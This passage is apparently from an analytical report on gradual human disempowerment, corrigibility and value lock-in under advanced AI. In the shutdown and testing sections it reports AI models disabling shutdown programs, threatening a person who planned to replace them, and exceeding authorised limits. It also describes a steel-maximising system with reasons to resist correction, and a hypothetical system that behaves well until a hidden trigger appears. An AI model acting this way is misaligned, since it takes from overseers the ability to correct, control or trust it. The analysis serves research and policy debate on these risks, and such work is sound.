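When the systems depend on one another, long-run influence is 1 − *a*/*r*, where *a* is the yearly loss and *r* is the rate of repair at full influence. Influence eventually disappears unless *r* is larger than *a*, and nobody has measured either rate.

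The sociological objection to the theory is mainly about *r*. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for containing only feedback that makes things worse and for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise, resist and fight over AI, perhaps well before the most powerful systems exist. The criticism is fair, because societies have rarely accepted large losses quietly, but resistance needs some leverage to succeed.

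### A general strike in two states

Suppose two governments each collect 1 billion a day in taxes and hold reserves of 10 billion. One gets most of its money from workers and the other from AI firms. Half of all workers go on strike and stop paying tax, while government spending stays the same.

| | State funded by workers | State funded by AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from workers | 80% | 5% |
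| Revenue lost to the strike | 40% | 2.5% |
| Days until reserves run out | 25 | 400 |

If the strikers have savings for 60 days, the first government runs out of money before they do, but the second can hold out long after their savings are gone. The first strike also stops trains and leaves hospitals without staff, while AI systems may keep most services running during the second.

A strike's force depends on whether the work can go on without the strikers, as well as on the source of the taxes. Suppose the AI firms still need people to repair power lines and data centres, and the strike halts 30 percent of their taxed business. The second government then loses 31 percent of its revenue, and its reserves last 32 days. Until machines can do the repairs too, a walkout by a few thousand technicians might achieve more than one by millions of office workers. The AI firms, by contrast, could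 threaten to move abroad and take up to 95 percent of the state's revenue with them.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the second kind of state with countries that depend on oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king promised roughly $130 billion for housing, jobs and benefits. A government that needs very little tax from its people can still fear them. Norway also earns a lot from oil but has remained democratic, probably because voters already controlled the state when companies found the oil. This supports the paper's advice to tax AI use early, while governments still have reason to care about their citizens. However, such a tax would itself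 make the state more dependent on AI firms.

### Related accounts

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an earlier version of this scenario, which he called "going out with a whimper", in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected machine learning to make people much better at reaching goals they can measure, but not at reaching the goals they care about. For example, a police force could reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. People would notice such failures and choose better measures at first, but eventually the system would become too complex for them to repair. Many would sense that something was wrong, but experts would disagree about whether it was. Countries that slowed down would fall behind.

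Christiano later explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) why people might be unable to reverse their reliance on AI. Once they had delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion artificial employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the employees could stop them from trying. In his account, AI systems pursue the wrong goals because nobody has learned to align them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if each system did what its developer wanted.

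A close variant of this argument focuses more on incentives. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, argued that AI that replaces labour will give society less reason to care about people and make those who already hold power more effective and harder to displace. He and Luke Drago developed the idea in *The intelligence curse*, an essay series named after the "resource curse" of oil states. They don't think this outcome is inevitable, and want people to build technology that keeps human work economically relevant.

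### Losing the ability to do without AI

People may also become unable to switch AI off because they have forgotten how to do its work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a drop of about 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 10.5).

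The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed between the two periods. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Workload or a change in the patients could have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had practised on more than 2,000 patients.

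*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, whose classes were randomly assigned to practise mathematics with only their books and notes, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version of the chatbot that gave hints written by teachers. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students with only books and notes, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without AI. Students with the version that gave hints did 127 percent better in practice than the book group and about as well on the exam.

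Shen and Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and was not significantly faster at the task. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it and may have been keener to learn anyway.

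Using AI can also leave people knowing more when they no longer have its help. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a specially designed AI tutor with a good interactive class for 194 Harvard physics students. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. Loss of skill therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the product makes users think, and customers may not always want a product that does.

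Reliance on AI can also weaken people's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against their own values. The researchers found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but such cases became more common over time, and users tended to rate these conversations more highly.

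Studies of individuals are weak evidence of whether a society could manage without AI. A country doesn't need every doctor to be able to work without it, as long as enough of them can and are able to teach the rest. Institutions can also require practice, as airlines do when they make pilots fly by hand in simulators. The greater danger is that newcomers never learn. If careers last 40 years and no recruit learns to work without AI from now on, a quarter of the profession will lack the skill after ten years and half after twenty. People would have time to notice the decline, but many of the best teachers will have retired by then.

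Skill also doesn't guarantee influence. A doctor may still be excellent at finding adenomas but have no leverage over a hospital that doesn't need her to look for them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) claims that every time an institution bypasses people, it erodes some of the expertise and standing they would need to contest its decisions. This is plausible, but experiments on students and doctors don't test it.

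### Whether AI agents could act for people

Davidson thinks people could lose their jobs without losing economic control. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI advisers can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50 percent. He accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and he expects great concentration of power. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that, unless the rich become far more generous, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality in such an economy.

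If only a few hundred owners could still correct an AI system, nearly everyone alive would have lost control of it, even though humanity as a whole would not have. This could happen whether or not those owners had set out to seize power.

One of the paper's authors replied to Davidson that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another commenter added that wages are a form of insurance, because a worker whose savings vanish can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Davidson didn't see why people would need the state's protection more than they do now, since it already enforces all property. He agreed that anyone living on redistributed taxes would need it more.

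*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that personal AI agents would somewhat help people without capital defend their interests, but that companies and governments would have agents with far more computing power. Someone who sues a large company today faces human lawyers, whom another human can sometimes outwit. A cheap agent might lose to an expensive one nearly every time. A company's agents could also work towards one goal, whereas millions of personal agents would first have to agree on one. Kulveit concludes that people also need a state that aims to strengthen its citizens. He wants researchers to have unequal AI systems bargain with each other, because it is not yet known how much extra computing power helps in a negotiation.

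### Whether law could preserve human influence

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on giving AI agents a corporate form, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that governments could tax AI systems with less harm to the economy than taxing people, because AI systems may not want leisure and so may have no reason to work less. *Policy myopia* also predicts that people will keep these formal rights, but it expects real power to move elsewhere.

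A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* compared the process to the British monarchy's loss of power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. A reader objected that kings hadn't lost their power quietly and gradually, since Charles I was executed. Both have a point. Charles recalled Parliament in 1640 because he needed taxes for a war against the Scots, which gave power over him to the people who could refuse him money. But he noticed that he was losing power and fought a civil war to get it back.

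Laws made early can give people a claim on income they don't earn. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly share of its oil fund since 1982. Davidson suggests something similar for AI, in which the state would give everyone capital and let them spend only the returns. Alaska's experience is only partly encouraging, because the governor cut the payment by about half in 2016 and the state's supreme court upheld the decision, even though Alaskans have both votes and jobs to defend their dividend with.

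### Whether less influence would be a harm

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), asked when humans had ever been in control. He wrote that a lone person has almost no power against a society united against him, but societies hardly ever unite like that. He thinks AI systems in China and America are just as unlikely to collude against people, and expects lasting checks and balances. This answers fears of a coordinated AI takeover better than it answers Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't require collusion, since rival companies can each replace their staff without consulting one another.

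Davidson goes further and thinks that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI system could be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make them. *Who's in Charge?* likewise distinguishes deferring to AI from disempowerment, since a patient who trusts a good surgeon may be acting on her own values. An author of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked whose wishes a government's AI systems would follow. People might merely approve the state's decisions if the systems served the state as an institution, while a republic would become a personal dictatorship if they served the president.

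People could be richer, healthier and better governed while having less influence than they do now. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that deciding which forms of influence matter is partly a value judgement. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. This second condition is the one that matters for correction. A patient can get another opinion if a surgeon begins to make mistakes, whereas a contented population with no way to overrule its AI systems would depend on those systems never going badly wrong.

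### Whether people would respond in time

The loss would be gradual, so Davidson expects people to understand it much better once it begins, and to have capable AI systems to help reverse it. He would therefore leave most of the work until later. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and their leaders would have strong selfish reasons to coordinate before they lost control themselves.

The authors doubt that leaders would act on these reasons. One suggested that a leader might agree to let AI take over after a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then, and that each leader who did so would put pressure on the rest. Even parties willing to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Good advice might not help either, because political leaders already choose bad advisers when better ones are available. Climate change is a discouraging precedent because governments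 have acted too slowly on it, even though it is gradual and visible.

People also lose leverage by waiting. In the strike example, workers with 60 days of savings can outlast the government only while they supply more than a third of its revenue. If their share starts at 80 percent and falls by two percentage points a year, a strike would work for about 23 years, but if it falls by ten points a year, a strike would work for less than five. By then they would still be paying a third of the state's taxes and might not feel powerless.

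## Whether a superintelligent system would hold its goals against correction

People who have lost their leverage over an AI system might still hope that someone else will change it. This might not happen, either because the system resists being changed or because its owners use an obedient system to keep society the way they like it. Making AI systems more obedient would help with the first problem, but it would also make them more useful to those owners.

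### Why almost any goal gives a reason to resist

Suppose a company builds an AI system to make as much steel as possible. The system predicts that it will make 100 million tonnes over the next decade with its current goal, but only 60 million if engineers change that goal to balance steel against clean air. It can compare these futures only by its current goal, under which more steel is better. It therefore has a reason to stop the engineers, even though nobody told it to protect itself. A system built to clean the air would have a similar reason to stop engineers who wanted more steel. A "goal" here is the kind of outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about, so a system can have one without having feelings.

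The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that such reasoning would lead almost all sufficiently advanced systems to protect their goals from modification, and that they would also tend to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), pointing out that the same few intermediate steps are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Both allowed for exceptions. For example, a system might change its goals if this made others willing to cooperate with it.

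Omohundro described these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he thought designers might be able to counteract them. The argument also applies only to systems that compare long-run futures and can foresee a change to their goals. A chess program ranks only positions on a board. Its own deletion is not among the outcomes it ranks, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to resist being deleted.

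### The problem of the off switch

Companies want AI systems that carry out long projects, so they can't avoid the problem by building only chess programs. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied how to make a system cooperate with correction despite its default reasons to resist. They concentrated on the simple case of a shutdown button. The system should shut down safely when someone presses the button, and it should not prevent people from pressing it or trick them into pressing it. Any new systems it builds should behave the same way.

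An obvious idea is to reward the steel system for shutting down. If it expects to score 100 by carrying on, the size of the reward matters a great deal:

| Reward for shutting down | What the system has a reason to do |
|---|---|
| 50 | Keep people away from the button |
| 100 | Neither prevent nor cause a shutdown |
| 150 | Get people to press the button |

Engineers could try to make the reward for shutting down always equal what the system expects to lose by it. The system would then not care whether anyone pressed the shutdown button, but it would also have no reason to keep the button working. If it could save a little money by building a second steelworks without a button, it would do so. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had been shown to meet all their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open".

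A working shutdown button is of little use if the system can talk people out of pressing it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Checking for inappropriate influence is harder than checking that a button works, because good advice also influences overseers.

### What tests of current models show

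Engineers train a language model on text and feedback rather than writing a goal into it directly, and nobody can fully predict what it will pursue as a result. Whether Omohundro's argument applies to such models is therefore partly a question for experiments.

Since 2025, researchers have placed AI models in staged situations where a person or a program is about to shut them down or replace them. Some models disabled the shutdown program to finish a task, or threatened the fictional person who planned to replace them. The results varied widely between models and often changed when researchers reworded the instructions. In 2026, agents also exceeded their authorised limits in real incidents, although this is not the same as resisting correction.

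These tests show that a model can resist correction even when no one trained it to, but not that it has a lasting goal it acts to protect. A model that disables a shutdown program may be giving too much weight to the instruction to finish its task, and a model that makes threats may be continuing a story in which threats seem likely. The developers could also still retrain or withdraw every model tested.

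Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence too, because a model that recognises the test may act differently elsewhere. Premise 2 requires that a superintelligent system both tend to resist correction and be able to resist it successfully. The tests mainly provide evidence about the tendency, while the ability would depend on what the system controlled by then.

### Preserving information

Owners who want to preserve their own values face the opposite problem, since they need a system that keeps doing what they intended. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make this feasible for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument doesn't require superintelligence and has three steps, which they call preserving information, executing intentions and preventing disruption.

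Founders have always had trouble leaving clear instructions. People can still read the Bible, for example, but they can't ask its authors about embryo research. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could store a whole AI system, or possibly a digital copy of a human mind, and consult it about cases nobody foresaw. The institution's founders could spend years explaining to the system exactly what they meant.

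The institution would also have to copy this information without introducing errors. Suppose it keeps three copies of a rule, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and goes by whatever at least two of them agree on. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. Each additional pair of copies makes an error about thirty times rarer. But even a small chance of a flaw that affects every copy puts a limit on what copying can achieve:

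| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority, independent errors only | Chance with an added 0.1% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.1% |

Finnveden and colleagues treat only small hardware faults as independent of one another. A meteor that hits a computer damages everything on it at once, so they would keep copies in many places around the world. Those copies would still share any mistake in the original. Identical copies of an AI model also have the same blind spots, so an argument that misleads one will probably mislead the rest.

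### Executing intentions

Human staff rarely carry out a founder's wishes exactly, because they also care about their families, safety and promotion. AI systems could do all the work instead if people knew how to align them with the founder's goals, but nobody can yet do this reliably. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a lock-in would require only a fairly easy version of alignment. Human-level systems would be enough, and they wouldn't have to share the founder's values in every detail. A dominant institution could also ban rival systems, so it could take as long as it liked to examine a slow but trustworthy design.

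The systems would still have to learn about a changing world, and this might alter their goals. The institution could often reset them to an earlier state it had tested. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them compare their conclusions. Systems that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot.

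Finnveden and colleagues don't expect ordinary human politics to continue if people build powerful AI without solving alignment. They think misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world. Those systems would resist correction by everyone. If people do solve alignment, the systems' owners could preserve their values.

### Preventing disruption

Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Other regimes have fallen to coups, or changed because their leaders died. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could avoid all three, because it would have no foreign enemies, its soldiers and officials wouldn't rebel, and its AI systems wouldn't die. With spare copies around the world and energy that didn't depend on sunlight, it could survive an asteroid impact like the one that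 killed the dinosaurs.

The system might also have to watch its human subjects. At the extreme, each person would have an AI guard. Computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, or $88,000 a year. Guards for eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. Computing would have to become 700 times cheaper for the guards to cost 1 percent of that output. The price has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so this would take about 12 to 37 years. Progress could be slower because chips are approaching physical limits, but an economy run by AI might also be much richer. Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would be enough, and that its main purpose would be to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

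They consider the arguments about information and disruption solid. They are less sure about executing intentions, because they can't rule out every way a system's values might change.

### Why MacAskill prefers "persistent path-dependence"

MacAskill builds on this work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, while in some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change society but never do. He also wants to include events that have lasting effects but still leave room for change. For example, the United States or China might come to dominate the world after building superintelligence. The winner's government could later change a great deal, but which country had won might still matter for a very long time.

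Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by how far an event narrows the likely outcomes. MacAskill thinks this is the best definition, but it makes lock-in just a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary between the two. He uses "persistent path-dependence" to mean effects that could easily not have happened, would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future is.

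In MacAskill's main example, a dominant power writes a constitution and aligns an AGI with the goal of enforcing it. The AGI either runs the country or settles disputes for police and military systems, which must all obey the constitution. The government stores copies of the original AGI in several places and regularly reloads one to check the systems in use. This is like Americans being able to ask James Madison what a clause of their constitution meant. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's systems would do.

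### The end of death and disruption

Death has limited how long any ruler's values can last. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who did die could still leave successors designed to agree with him. A population designed to love its government would need no surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. Even without a dictator, parents and companies could make the moral views of the day persist by giving them to each new generation or AI system.

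The evidence is mixed on how much political change depends on leaders dying. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators apparently lose power in other ways, so ending death would do little to prolong their rule unless AI also protected them from coups and invasions.

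MacAskill expects AI to do this as well. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes, and loyal machines would help them prevent rebellions. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once people had discovered nearly everything. Conquest would end if one country dominated the others, or if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Defence might be especially easy in space, where the first settlers of a star system could perhaps keep it forever.

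### Entrenchment that extends itself

A government doesn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can guarantee itself only ten years in power. It uses those years to secure another 20, then those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After ten such periods, the government would have been in power for 10,230 years.

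Whether a government can keep power indefinitely depends on how its risk of losing power changes over time. If the risk is 10 percent in every period, the government has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods and will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the government has about an 81 percent chance of never falling. Past governments have not steadily reduced their risk in this way, but they also could not appoint officials who never aged or changed sides.

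The American founders put liberal values into a constitution that has survived for more than two centuries. MacAskill thinks even they might help shape the very long-run future if the United States builds superintelligence first and bases AI-enforced institutions on those values.

He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If three independent and equally important questions determined how good the future would be, settling one of them would reduce the variance by a third. The standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between an outcome and the average, would fall by only 18 percent. So by his estimate, most of the uncertainty about the future would remain. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes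 will happen.

Most of the reduction he expects comes from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. If he is right, people who want to keep the future correctable should worry at least as much about what owners do with obedient AI systems as about systems that rebel.

### Correctable by whom

An AI system that obeys its owner perfectly is corrigible, but it may make society impossible for anyone else to correct. For example, a president's army and police might be AI systems that accept every order and update from the president's office. Engineers testing these systems would find no resistance, yet no soldier would ever side with citizens who wanted to remove the president.

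| What the system does | Whether its owner can correct it | Whether everyone else can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Resists any change to its goals | No | No |
| Obeys one owner | Yes | Only through the owner |
| Enforces a constitution that nobody can amend | No | No |
| Obeys officials whom voters can replace | Yes, while in office | Yes, by voting |

Carey and Everitt describe corrigibility in relation to a human overseer, and much depends on who the overseer is. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. Such an institution could be a dictatorship, or it could be a democracy in which AI systems prevent coups and obey election results.

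The two dangers combine if the owners deliberately build a system that even they can't change. They might do this to stop their successors from undoing their work, or to convince a rival that they will keep a promise. Such a system would behave like one that had developed its own resistance to correction, except that people would have chosen its goals.

This makes it hard to treat corrigibility as a complete answer to premise 2. Corrigibility research protects people from an AI system that pursues goals nobody wanted, but protecting them from whoever controls the system is mostly up to constitutions, courts and elections. These would have to bind the owners before the owners stopped needing anyone's cooperation.

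### Whether values would stay fixed

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that something can last forever without keeping the same values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their aims often change greatly. Software doesn't age, yet it stops working properly as the systems around it change. Hanson doubted that an AGI's values would be in a separate part of the system that learning couldn't affect.

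Finnveden and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an AGI's values could drift as it learns. If an AGI kept its values in a separate file, an institution could preserve them by copying the file. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so a new experience can shift them. If an AGI's values are spread out in the same way, copying it perfectly wouldn't keep them fixed once it started to learn. A goal could also change in effect while its wording stayed the same, because it depends on other concepts. A system that protects "persons", for example, might revise its idea of what a person is.

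Resets and supervision would probably catch a lot of this drift, but tests can't cover everything. For example, a disloyal system could behave well until it saw the factors of some enormous number. It could easily check them by multiplication, but testers would have no practical way to find them, so they couldn't stage that situation. They might discover the plan by examining the system's internal workings, if they understood those workings well enough.

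An institution still worried about drift could forbid its systems to consider unsettling ideas, and could even halt philosophy and technology altogether. This would be much safer for an institution with no rivals, because one with competitors would risk falling behind them.

Drift would also be a poor substitute for correction. If a ruling system's values changed at random over thousands of years, the future would be less predictable, but people still wouldn't be choosing it and could be as powerless as if the values had never changed.

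### Whether rivals would keep change alive

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered the argument for lock-in one of the weaker parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he thought that technology could end most causes of social change, including ageing, natural disasters and governments' limited control over their people. He was much less sure that it would end competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad.

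Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns for generations while it was fairly isolated, according to *AGI and Lock-in*. That custom ended because outsiders didn't share it. Japan's government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Hanson had criticised Karnofsky on these grounds. In Karnofsky's summary, the critique implied a future in which the population grows until nearly everyone has to work almost all the time to survive. Karnofsky replied that such a future would also be predictable. If competition always favoured the most aggressive and hard-working beings, they would eventually fill the galaxy, whatever anyone had hoped for. He distinguished this outcome from lock-in by a government, and from a truly dynamic future that stays unpredictable, perhaps because people have taken steps to protect its diversity.

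Competition may therefore keep a society changing without making it correctable. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. One of its historical examples is agriculture, which spread because of competitive pressure and not because anyone decided on it. The fish farmers who removed their filters were under similar pressure.

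Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between countries or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle stop such pressures. Karnofsky gives very similar reasons why competition might end. The first country to develop advanced AI might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack. So the conditions that would let humanity choose its future would also let a small group make that choice for everyone else.

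Hanson is more worried about this danger than about competition. He expects competition to make values more alike in the long run, but thinks this would happen much faster if people gave a central authority the power to regulate it. MacAskill favours limits on how dominant any country can become, and would like humanity to spend a long time reflecting before it makes irreversible choices. Hanson replied that any authority strong enough to enforce this could also make its own values permanent.

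MacAskill and Hanson disagree partly about how fast AI will advance. MacAskill thinks that even a small lead could soon become decisive, because AI systems would speed up their own improvement. Hanson has long doubted such a hard takeoff. If he is right, several powers will probably develop advanced AI at about the same time, and none will be able to impose a constitution on the rest. That wouldn't help people whose own government used AI to entrench itself.

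### Feasible is not probable

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a very long lock-in would be feasible, but they don't claim that it is likely. They suggest that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that they couldn't later change. They expect powerful groups would find it harder to agree on a plan than to pay for it.

MacAskill goes further and thinks it fairly likely that some people would try to entrench their values. Rulers have often destroyed competing beliefs. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. This history is good evidence that rulers want to entrench their values, but many who tried failed. MacAskill puts the chance that an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress, will begin within ten years at over one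 in three, according to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025). Even then, lock-in would require several more things to go the rulers' way.

Karnofsky gives another reason to expect a permanent state eventually. A society could close off its options in any year, and it may never get the chance to reopen them. If the chance of entering a permanent state were 0.1 percent a year, it would probably happen within a thousand years. The chance of it happening by 2100 would be only about 7 percent, so this argument alone gives little support to the claim that the window is closing now.

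Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) called several of MacAskill's basic claims contentious, including his views that society is fairly easy to shape now and that history shows flexibility giving way to rigidity. The sudden end of footbinding after a thousand years is a counterexample to that pattern. Proponents can reply that footbinding depended on parents who could change their minds, whereas a system of loyal machines would not depend on such people. The reply is reasonable, but it makes their case rest more on predictions about AI than on any pattern in history.

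### When lock-in might be good

Some features of society might be worth making permanent. Few people would want their descendants to reconsider every few decades whether to allow slavery or the use of weapons that could destroy civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability may be necessary to prevent a worse lock-in later. A country that never protects its elections, for example, may one day elect someone who abolishes them.

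Germany's 1949 constitution already does something like this by forbidding any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy. The American constitution shows the danger of this method. Article V prevented any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. The founders protected the slave trade as well as liberal values, so an AI system that enforced their wishes forever would have had to enforce both.

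MacAskill opposes locking in a detailed plan. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued that people don't know enough about the best possible future to aim directly for it. Locking in today's best guesses would also lock in errors that nobody has noticed yet.

A more cautious approach would be to protect only the means of correction, such as elections, free speech and independent courts, and to leave everything else open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that is stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. But an AI system that protected the means of correction could not be fully corrigible. If an elected president ordered it to cancel the next election, a fully corrigible system would obey, and one that refused would be resisting the person responsible for it. Its designers would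 have to specify in advance which orders it should refuse, and they would need a way to fix that list if it was wrong.

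## Whether advanced AI would help to correct collective problems

People have known about climate change, nuclear weapons and many diseases for decades without solving them. Optimists about AI argue that advanced AI would supply the knowledge, forecasts and negotiating skill that people lack. If they are right, a society with AI could correct more problems than one without it, so the opportunity for correction is growing. Weak evidence for premise 1 helps their case, because the worse people are at solving these problems alone, the more they stand to gain from waiting for better tools.

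In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He hopes it would also speed up growth in poor countries and help citizens find compromises.

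MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also expect AI to speed up research, but they write more about how it could improve decisions. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they write that "well-curated AI advice could radically improve on unaided human judgement". For example, people could check an AI forecaster's predictions and come to trust it enough to take its advice on harder questions. They think people will need this help because AI will also create new problems very quickly. If a century of technological change arrived in a decade, people would have a tenth of the usual time to think about it.

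### What blocks a solution

More intelligence helps only where a lack of it holds people back. Amodei discusses this as the "marginal returns to intelligence" and gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little by hiring more pilots. Even with more intelligence, experiments may take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and people may refuse to change their laws or habits.

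Three obstacles are common in collective problems:

- Missing knowledge. Nobody knows how to prevent Alzheimer's disease, for example.
- Missing agreement. People would all gain from a common plan, but they can't settle on one or don't trust each other to keep to it. Americans took 20 years to agree on fairer rules for allocating donated kidneys.
- Opposed interests. Someone does better if the problem continues, as tax-software companies do when tax returns are complicated.

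Most large problems involve more than one of these obstacles, and removing one can shrink another.

### Alzheimer's disease

Amodei thinks biology is short of good ideas. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He also cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, although it does only one narrow task. He guesses that AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

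He expects better measuring tools to reveal what causes Alzheimer's disease, after which doctors might be able to prevent it fairly simply. The damage may be very hard to reverse in people who already have it.

Discovering drugs faster wouldn't by itself make testing them faster. If finding a preventive drug took 20 years and testing it took 10, making discovery ten times faster would cut the total from 30 years to 12. Even instant discovery would save only two more years unless AI also shortened the tests. Amodei points out that regulators approved the first COVID vaccines within nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well. But people could catch COVID within weeks, whereas Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. To test a preventive drug for Alzheimer's, researchers would have to wait or find a reliable early sign of the disease, which AI might help them do.

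Hardly anyone stands to lose from a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so once one was found, most of the remaining work would be distributing it. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

### Removing carbon dioxide from the air

Amodei also expects AI research to make it much cheaper to limit climate change, for example by improving machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Removing the 320 billion tonnes in UNEP's most favourable scenario would cost $96 trillion at $300 a tonne, which is most of the world's annual economic output, but $16 trillion at $50 a tonne.

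Even if AI made it cheaper to remove carbon dioxide from the air, somebody would still have to pay for it. If a tonne does $200 of damage worldwide and one country suffers a tenth of that, the country gains only $20 by removing a tonne. If removal costs $50, the country has no selfish reason to pay, although the world would gain four times the cost. AI would have to lower the cost below $20 before the country acted without a treaty.

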